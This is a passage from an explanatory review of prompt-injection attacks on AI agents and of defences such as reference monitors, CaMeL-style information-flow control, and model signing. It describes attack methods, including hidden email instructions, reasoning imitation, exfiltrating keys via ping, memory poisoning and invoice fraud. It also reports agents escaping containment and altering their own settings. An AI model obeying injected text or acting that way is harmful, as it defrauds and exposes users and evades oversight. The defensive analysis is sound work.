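4. The extra reward is *s* × (1 − *E*), where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails.

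A reworded old trick and a strange text that fails therefore both earn almost nothing extra. This generator produced 8,299 working attacks against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and training on them gave the strongest defence in all four combinations. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack succeeded in 20 percent of tasks. The size of PISmith's collection was therefore probably not the problem in itself. He and colleagues note that the generators also differed in how they sampled attacks, which leaves some doubt about the cause.

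OpenAI had already proposed ways to reward variety in automated attacks while keeping them effective. PISmith and RL-Hammer also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

The complete PIPETTE method also changes the defender's training. The agent learns to check whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's task. The researchers then score every token the agent writes during an attack by comparing its probability if the model were told to ignore the hidden instruction with its probability if the model were told to obey it. Training encourages tokens that are more probable in the first case. An agent that makes one wrong tool call in a long task therefore gets more precise feedback than a single zero for the whole task.

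Under the stronger adaptive search, the complete method cut the attack success rate on the 40 tasks from 92.5 to 10 percent for gpt-oss-20b and from 70 to 5 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks after training, up from 62 percent before. The reductions in attack success are large, but the model that wrote the adaptive attacks had only 4 billion parameters and about 250 attempts per task. A more capable attacker might have succeeded more often.

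### The public competition of 2026

People can be more inventive than a small attacking model. Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI, which offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

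Each participant saw a conversation in which an agent was working on an ordinary task, and could write text into one gap in an email, a file or a web page. The participant knew exactly which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to make the agent mark another email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

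Most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in all but 7 of the 41 scenarios a language model then judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. The secrecy requirement is realistic for the accounts agent, since a clerk who sees nothing wrong in the end-of-day summary has little reason to search the log of tool calls.

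The rule also lowers the published rates, because an attempt that hijacked the agent but left a trace in the reply counted as a failed attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply passed the check for traces in about 53 percent of those cases, which gives an overall rate of 8.5 percent, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 0.5 percent, and its reply passed the check in about 24 percent of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it must have taken that action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. For a company whose payments go out automatically, the relevant figure is the higher rate of harmful actions, whether or not the reply shows a trace.

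The results are less reassuring when measured by scenario than by attempt. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks on every model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of them. The attack success rate was highest, at 4.8 percent, for agents that called tools through text, as the accounts agent does. It was 3.1 percent for agents that operated a screen and 2.5 percent for coding agents.

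Dziemian and colleagues then tested whether attacks that had succeeded against one model also worked on others. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore get a very low attack success rate that is little evidence of robustness.

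With small changes, one template that presented the task as a simulation with a control panel worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. The most successful type of attack overall imitated the model's reasoning. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can wrongly treat such text as their own reasoning. However, most models in the competition had their reasoning mode switched off, so the result may not hold for models that reason before acting.

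The participants had advantages that most criminals lack, including a view of the whole conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore consider the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks within a single turn. They also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models. However, participants could test an attack privately before submitting it, and every private trial counted as an attempt, so the rates depend partly on how they experimented. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors, and Anthropic proposed the competition. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which reduced the chance of anyone favouring or targeting a particular company.

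### What developers report

Gray Swan later built a second benchmark with government institutes and model developers. It contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that the testers selected for working on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, gives results for Anthropic's own models and rival models, from tests that Anthropic ran itself.

| Model | Developer | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts |
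|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker did better with one attempt against Sol than with fifteen against Opus 5. Anthropic tested the Claude models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, some of which may include safeguards, which would tend to favour the rivals. The results may also favour newer models. After the earlier competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the successful attacks on its own models so that it could improve them, and a newer model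 may have learned from attacks that resemble those in the benchmark.

In an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that direct attacks by GPT-Red, delivered through chat, succeeded against Sol about 0.05 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded much more often, at 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. OpenAI's test therefore showed Luna to be the most robust of the three and Sol the least, while Anthropic found the reverse. Anthropic also found almost no difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had claimed a sixfold improvement against direct attacks. A buyer of the accounts agent should give more weight to tests of indirect attacks, because the thief writes to the agent by email.

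Robustness also varies with the task. Anthropic ran further tests with attackers that had improved their methods through practice. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts in a browser but only 0.45 percent in coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in both settings, but worse when it operated a computer screen.

Letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason before acting reduced the rate from 17.4 to 7.0 percent in coding tasks but increased it from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the browser. A company therefore can't assume that a good result in one setting or mode applies to its own agent.

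Even two results for the same kind of work may not be comparable. In an older browser test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0 percent without safeguards. Its successor, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 31.5 percent in the newer test. Anthropic had changed both the scenarios and the attacks, so we can't conclude from these rates that the newer model was weaker.

### How the risk grows with repeated attempts

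The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to succeed, which can make it overestimate the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, with success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. With *p* at 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred.

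The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of the scenarios and never succeeds in the other 37 percent. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5, or 4.7 percent. Attackers will have succeeded in 34 percent of scenarios after ten attempts and in 63 percent after a hundred. These values almost exactly match the reported ones. Other mixtures would fit too, including one where attacks on the safer scenarios succeed very rarely, so three numbers aren't enough to prove that any scenario is completely safe.

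The Opus 5 card contains a more detailed example. The table compares the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded with the number the formula predicts if every scenario had the average success rate. All results are for the model with reasoning on and no added safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate per attempt | Successful scenarios predicted | Successful scenarios observed |
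|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | about 40 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 percent), all in the same scenario. The attack worked about 7.5 percent of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13. In the browser test, the roughly 48 successes were all in 11 scenarios, where the attacks worked more than 40 percent of the time. An average success rate below 1 percent can therefore include scenarios in which attacks often succeed.

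The average attack success rate may mislead a company with one accounts agent. The company is safer than the average suggests if its agent resembles one of the resistant scenarios, but a few emails may be enough for an attack to succeed if it resembles a weak one. A useful report therefore gives the results for each scenario, or at least the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios in which attackers succeeded, and the number of attempts.

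Differences between scenarios make the formula overestimate the risk, but an attacker who learns from failures can still raise the risk above the formula's prediction, so that prediction is not a worst case.

### What a near-zero rate leaves open

In the same coding scenarios, the same kind of attacker succeeded in 7.03 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56 percent against Opus 5, which is real progress. An attacker would need roughly twelve times as many attempts for each success, and each failure gives the company another chance to notice. Anthropic adds that its test attackers could practise on the exact scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up.

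The attacker in the coding test practised on the scenarios, but against earlier models, and the testers then applied its methods to Opus 5. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well Opus 5 would withstand someone who spends weeks attacking it directly. Attack collections are also limited, because they contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of. To rule out every attack within a defined range, a developer would need a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness.

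A run of failures is also weak evidence about much longer runs. If an attack has a 0.1 percent chance of success, 200 independent attempts will all fail about 82 percent of the time, and the tester will then record a success rate of zero. Over 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99 percent. An attacker can spread those attempts over thousands of agents because, as Anthropic points out, one text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. No single victim would then see anything unusual.

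Some of the most striking attack success rates of zero were measured on a model with added safeguards, not on the model alone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's added safeguards switched on. Without those safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the scenarios.

Robustness to injected instructions does not protect an agent from false information. He et al. train their agent to accept data from outside content but never a new goal. A fraudulent invoice that changes the account number but contains no hidden instructions is allowed under that rule.

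## Limits on what a misled agent can do

A company can't always keep an attacker from misleading the model, but it can control which of the model's requests take effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three universities and elsewhere, argues for making that control the main defence.

### Why treat the model as untrusted

The argument has four premises:

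1. Attackers can influence part of what an agent reads, such as an email or a tool's output, and the model may then request a harmful action. It may also request one by mistake, or because training gave it a goal its developers did not intend.
2. Nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse every harmful instruction. Attackers repeatedly got past the defences that researchers built into image classifiers, and they have since done the same to language models without much extra effort.
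3. Engineers already know how to build secure systems from unreliable parts. An operating system, for example, controls which files a program may open without assuming that the program is safe.
4. A model affects the outside world only through tools and other interfaces, where ordinary software can check each request before it runs.

The paper concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security at those interfaces, so that a harmful request fails regardless of its cause. An attacker who fools the accounts agent's model into requesting a change to a bank account still hasn't breached the system if the harness refuses the request.

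The second premise is partly a prediction, since the paper only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. However, the conclusion needs only the weaker claim that some attacks still succeed, which developers' own test results support. The fourth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the software has to cover every route to the outside world. This is easier for the accounts agent, which has only a handful of tools, than for an agent that can run any shell command and so has a huge number of routes.

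### Five principles for checking requests

A reference monitor sits outside the model and checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. It is part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For an agent, these also include the operating system, the sandbox and the policy, but not the model and usually not the tools.

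The paper draws on five established principles:

- Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its present task needs. An agent that is filing invoices does not need permission to edit the register.
- Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request and the agent has no way around it. A check on the register tool is not enough if the agent can also change the register by importing a spreadsheet.
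- A tamper-resistant trusted computing base is one that the agent cannot alter. The accounts agent must not be able to edit its own list of permitted tools.
- Secure information flow restricts where data may go after the agent has obtained it. The agent may read a supplier's prices, but they must not end up in a reply to a rival.
- The last principle, which the authors call "Human Weak Link", makes allowance for human error. People approve requests they don't understand, write policies that are too loose and introduce bugs into the monitor.

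Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent may get a different job with every request, so its permissions have to change too. A language model could write a new policy each time, but its output may not match what the user meant. One argument against using a language model as the monitor is that it has no exact specification of what it will allow.

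### Eleven attacks on real agents

The authors apply the principles to eleven attacks on commercial agents and AI tools. Most of the attacks violated more than one principle.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | Microsoft 365 Copilot hid private data in a link for the user to click |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin could make its whole file system public |
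| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed dangerous control codes from a model to the terminal |
| Tamper-resistant trusted computing base | 2 | The coding agent Amp changed its own settings to allow new commands |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal |

In one attack on Claude Code, instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and send them out with the `ping` command. The tool asked for human approval before running many network commands, but its developers had listed `ping` as safe. The agent hid the keys in the internet address that `ping` looks up before making contact. Another attack planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the app send the user's later conversations to the attacker.

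The bank-account fraud fits the same framework. The agent could edit a register it only needed to read, which violates least privilege. An account number from a stranger's email also entered a trusted record, which violates secure information flow.

These counts do not show how common each failure is, because the authors chose the cases. Ten of the eleven come from one security blog, Embrace The Red, which is also among the authors' affiliations. The classification also involves judgement. The authors' text lists excess privilege as another cause of the ChatGPT memory attack, but their table does not. Secure information flow probably covers all eleven cases because the authors apply it so broadly, both when secrets leave the system and when an agent acts on instructions from an unknown source.

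The analysis did not involve rebuilding the agents to test whether better controls would have stopped the attacks. For several cases, it describes a complete defence as an open research problem. It therefore supports using the principles to find weaknesses, but it does not measure how much protection they give.

### Two objections to the argument

"Resilience by design for AI agents" argues against relying on a robust model instead of outside controls, because a model has to interpret an ambiguous request to decide what the user authorised. Its decision can vary between runs or change when an attacker rewords the text. Adding a second model to guard the first may not help, because attackers can optimise text against each of them and bypass both. Some developers might still prefer to rely on a robust model, and the paper accepts that training has made hijacking much rarer, while outside controls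 need engineering work, slow the agent down and block some useful tasks.

The reply about ambiguity is only partly convincing, because whoever writes the policy has to interpret the same ambiguous wishes. A written policy still helps because people can read and correct it before the agent acts. The reply about variation is stronger. A failure rate below 1 percent may be acceptable if the worst result is an email in the wrong folder, but not if one failure redirects all future payments to a thief.

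Others object that a sufficiently capable model will escape any containment, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The authors answer that the containment there violated several of their principles, so the incident does not show that containment must fail. This answer is hard to disprove, because after almost any escape an expert can name a principle that was violated. It would be more persuasive if experts could reliably find these violations before an agent does.

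The paper concedes that large, general-purpose services are difficult to secure, so the objection is most serious for agents that install software or use shared infrastructure. A company can more realistically check every route open to an agent that only reads invoices and adds payments. Written policies also have an advantage over training. If the monitor works correctly, a stricter policy still blocks everything the old one blocked, but a newly trained model may fall for attacks that the old model resisted.

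### Design patterns and what each gives up

A reference monitor can block a bad request, but designers can also build an agent so that hostile text can't lead to certain requests at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns for doing this. All of them follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably meet this rule, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

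| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to what the actions find | Very little through outside content |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Adding steps after learning something new | Change the content of planned calls |
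| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into separate documents | Falsify the answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Letting the planner respond to what the text contains | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
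| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Handling cases the program did not foresee | Change the data the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer may need | Hide instructions in the text that remains |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a simple design, one malicious file could contain instructions to send other files to an attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get the malicious file counted as an invoice, but could do the same by writing a fake invoice.

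How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on its job. The researchers expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because untrusted text should rarely need to affect which actions it takes or their order. An attacker could still exploit a planned reply, for example by making the assistant encode private information in invisible characters.

### How CaMeL works

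CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. It adds information-flow control, which means labelling data by source or sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted content. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
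2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values carries their labels too.
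5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check. The policy is a short Python function that examines the call, its values and their labels, and then allows or refuses it.

The planning model never sees the values, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot reach it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyzes this kind of design. If the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add a call, but it can make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, which the plan will then use.

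The labels and policies deal with these wrong answers. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message, but an attacker has posted a false address there. The agent makes exactly the calls in its plan, but the message goes to the attacker. A policy can prevent this by blocking messages to any address that came from an untrusted source.

### The accounts agent under a fixed plan

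Suppose a clerk asks the accounts agent to process the day's invoices. For each email, a CaMeL-style planner might write a program like this:

```
fields = quarantined_model(email, "order number, amount")
order = find_order(fields.order_number)
if fields.amount == order.amount:
    add_payment(order)
else:
    send_to_clerk(email)
```

The payment tool takes the supplier and the amount from the company's own order, and the account number from the register.

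When the email with the white text arrives, the quarantined model reads the hidden paragraph, but it can return only an order number and an amount. No line of the program edits the register or saves a note, so the false account number is never saved. The attack fails before any policy check, even if the hidden paragraph completely misleads the model.

An attacker can still lie in the two fields. If an invoice gives the number of a real order and the right amount, the program adds the payment, even if the goods have not arrived. An outside thief gains nothing, because the money goes to the real supplier's account, but a dishonest supplier could get paid early this way. If the company also allows invoices to exceed the order by 5 percent to cover freight, the supplier can claim the extra 5 percent every time, and the company's rules would permit every step.

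The bank-account fraud becomes possible again if the clerk asks the agent to process invoices "and update any supplier details that have changed". The program then needs a line that copies an account number from the email into the register. If an attacker's email says that the supplier has moved to another bank and gives the attacker's account number, the fixed plan will put that number in the register, even if the email contains no hidden instructions.

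A policy that blocks account numbers received by email would prevent this, but it would also block every legitimate change sent that way, so a clerk still has to phone the supplier to confirm the change.

### What tests of CaMeL show

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. They used 16 ordinary tasks and nine attacks and repeated each test three times, with the policy checks on and off. Some attacked runs did not finish, so the last column covers only completed ones.

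| Policy checks | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Few attacks succeeded even without policy checks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the task would never include. In the other 47, the plan could contain everything the attacker needed. The original bank-account fraud belongs to the larger group because the accounts agent's fixed program doesn't include the call it needs, but it moves to the smaller group when the clerk asks for supplier details to be updated.

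Two of the five successful attacks show that a fixed plan can be too broad. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. Telling the accounts agent to follow any instructions in a supplier's email would create the same weakness.

On these numbers, the policy checks seem to block a lot of work for little added security, cutting completed tasks by almost half to prevent five successful attacks out of 622. But AgentDojo's attacks are static, and an adaptive attacker could succeed more often. The size of the loss is also uncertain because the test used only 16 different tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 37.5 percent completion rate extends almost 27 percentage points in each direction.

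*SecureClaw* (2026) proposes a rival defence to CaMeL and reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL might have done better in its original set-up, since the rival's developers adapted the code.

Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. CaMeL's developers saw an attack of the same kind succeed in their original evaluation and considered it outside their threat model. Information-flow control can stop such a payment only by blocking all use of the file's contents.

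AgentDojo normally gives the model a chance to resist an attack, so its results partly reflect the model's robustness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead inserts the malicious tool call directly in its main security test, as if the attacker already controlled the model. This makes it a better test of controls outside the model. The test still needs a run without those controls for comparison, because some inserted calls fail even then when the data they require is missing.

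### Gaps in CaMeL and its 2026 successors

A CaMeL agent may no longer be safe when it works with other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator gave tasks to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

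The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with a separate channel for untrusted data, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. In tests without data policies on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately and 0.0 percent with the new channel. The last two rates barely differ, but the constructed attack proves that securing each agent does not guarantee that the system is secure. A company that follows the joint guide's advice to split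 work between agents therefore also has to control what those agents pass to each other.

Information can also leak despite label tracking. Suppose a program sets a flag to "high" and changes it to "low" only if a confidential price is below 100 euros. If the program skips the change, the flag keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the price is at least 100 euros. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this type in CaMeL. They also found that an attacker could extract a secret bit by bit through repeated attempts, because CaMeL does not track the loop that restarts a failed program. They designed their own programming language to close such gaps and checked its security proofs by computer.

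Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL differently, by checking the program before it runs. Their software, CaMeLoT, maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules about the order of events. For example, a company could require a phone check before any change of account number. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. Checking in advance avoids half-finished tasks, but CaMeLoT can also reject safe programs because it does not work out exactly how often a loop will run.

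In TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent works in an ordinary loop instead of being split into a planner and a quarantined model, but it writes code in a language whose compiler rejects forbidden data flows. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, and only one attack was counted as successful. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another. The benchmark counted that mention as a successful attack, which is more a flaw in the scoring than in TACIT.

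### What the limits cost

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently makes agents slower and increases their token use. The increase depends heavily on the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares two designs for agents that operate a computer screen. The design based on CaMeL had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. The design based on the information-flow system FIDES had an overhead of 29.6 times, because it sent the full history to the planner again at every step.

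Lost tasks are a more serious drawback, although the agent ought to refuse some of them. Garby and colleagues cite a test of another defence, TypeGuard, on AgentDojo's 21 workplace-chat tasks. Turning on its policies reduced the number of completed tasks from 15 to 8, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow. A benchmark that counts every refusal as a failure therefore overstates the loss to a company that would not want those tasks done.

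The accounts agent should lose less than a general assistant, because it does the same job hundreds of times a day. A programmer can write and test its plan once, and have the agent send unusual invoices to a clerk.

#### Labels that spread

Information-flow control also becomes too restrictive when untrusted labels spread to trusted data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) explains that FIDES gives the planner's conversation the combined labels of all its messages. FIDES does this because nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of its input a model used for an answer. Once the planner has read one supplier's email, FIDES treats everything the planner writes afterwards as untrusted.

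CaMeL's separate variables reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the accounts agent's program, the order comes from the company's own files, but the agent looks it up using a number from an email, so under strict rules the order carries the email's label. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an example policy that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount has an untrusted label. This policy would block every payment in the program.

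A designer can make an exception by treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, which is called endorsement. This is safest when the attacker has only a few choices. If the company has 500 open orders, an attacker who supplies a false order number can only select one of them, which is at most about 9 bits of influence (log₂ 500). Endorsing an account number is riskier because it has far more possible values, any of which could belong to a thief.

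*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists several possible ways to make labels more precise, all of which still need research. For example, researchers could remove one input and measure how much the agent's action changes.

#### Approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an agent that has access to the policies for its tools and the current label of its conversation. This lets it plan to avoid reading untrusted data unnecessarily, and it asks the user to endorse the untrusted data it does need to read. For private information, it asks the user to approve each tool call, because whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the situation.

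Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, however, that even a careful user may approve an email without noticing data hidden in invisible characters. They add that reviewing actions is much harder through a voice assistant than on a screen.

Randori needs fewer approvals because the planning model writes the endorsements into its program before the agent reads anything untrusted. This increased the share of ordinary tasks Randori completed from 62.5 to 75 percent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 54.2 to 64.6 percent with MiMo-v2.5. But it also made possible the two attacks that succeeded against Randori, and nothing prevents a planning model from endorsing too much. For the accounts agent, a designer could endorse order numbers once, when writing the program, but a clerk must endorse each new account number.

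## What can be verified about a model and its agent

Limits on an agent's authority protect a company only if the company is running the model, harness and policy it thinks it is. Verifiability can refer to several claims. The company with the accounts-payable agent might want to check that the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are the ones the developer published. It might also want evidence that this model generated a particular tool call, that the model will never act on a fraudulent invoice, or that the payment policy matches what the finance director intended.

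| Claim | Methods | Cost | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are the published ones | Hashes and signatures | Low | Whether the published model is safe |
| This model produced this output | Attestation, proofs, recomputation | Low to very high | Whether the output is right |
| The model has a behavioural property | Formal verification, randomized smoothing | Prohibitive for large models | Inputs outside the range covered |
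| The policy says what the user meant | Translation and comparison | Mostly people's time | Situations nobody compared |

### The weights are the published ones

An attacker who breaks into a download site could alter a model's files. To make this detectable, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The attacker could also replace a hash stored on the same site, so the publisher signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

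OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies this to AI models. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, the format covers them all with one signature:

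1. The publisher hashes every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest and distributes the signature as a separate file.
3. The company checks the signature and confirms that it belongs to the publisher it expected.
4. The company hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes reducing this risk by issuing the publisher a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record of signing events. The log lets a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name, but does not prevent the signing.

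Signing a model takes little time. A computer that hashes one gigabyte per second would check a 60-gigabyte model in a minute, and can go faster by hashing several files at once. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The guide recommends signing as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter the model before publication. It also recommends checking the signature immediately after download and again just before loading the model.

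A successful check proves that the files are the ones the named publisher signed. CoSAI notes that a successful check does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Similarly, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that an agent should not trust signed documentation and code just because their origin is certain. A company that rents a closed model cannot run the check, because it never receives the files.

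### This model produced this output

A company that rents a model sees only its answers. The provider could save money by running a smaller model than advertised, or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its numbers with fewer bits). Either change could make an agent less secure. In Anthropic's tests, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company that paid for Sol but got Luna would face a higher risk of a successful attack.

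Honest providers make mistakes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. Some of them reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics about tool calls.

#### Hardware attestation

Some chips can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change through software. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware of what is running there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a set-up with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). The Intel processor measures the software at launch and signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The GPU supplies its own signed report. The customer compares both with the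 expected values before sending any data. The measurement covers the software but not the model's weights, so the software must check the hash of the weights for the customer to know which model is running.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with the protection on and off. With good configuration, a model of 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5 percent of its throughput on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. Poor configuration raised the loss to 30 to 40 percent. Most of the loss comes from encrypting traffic between chips, while the calculations run at nearly full speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured losses of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's older H100 GPUs.

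Neither figure measures how well the protection works. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, assumed it was secure. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that still counted as fully trusted, so they could sign false reports. They also ran GPU workloads without any protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

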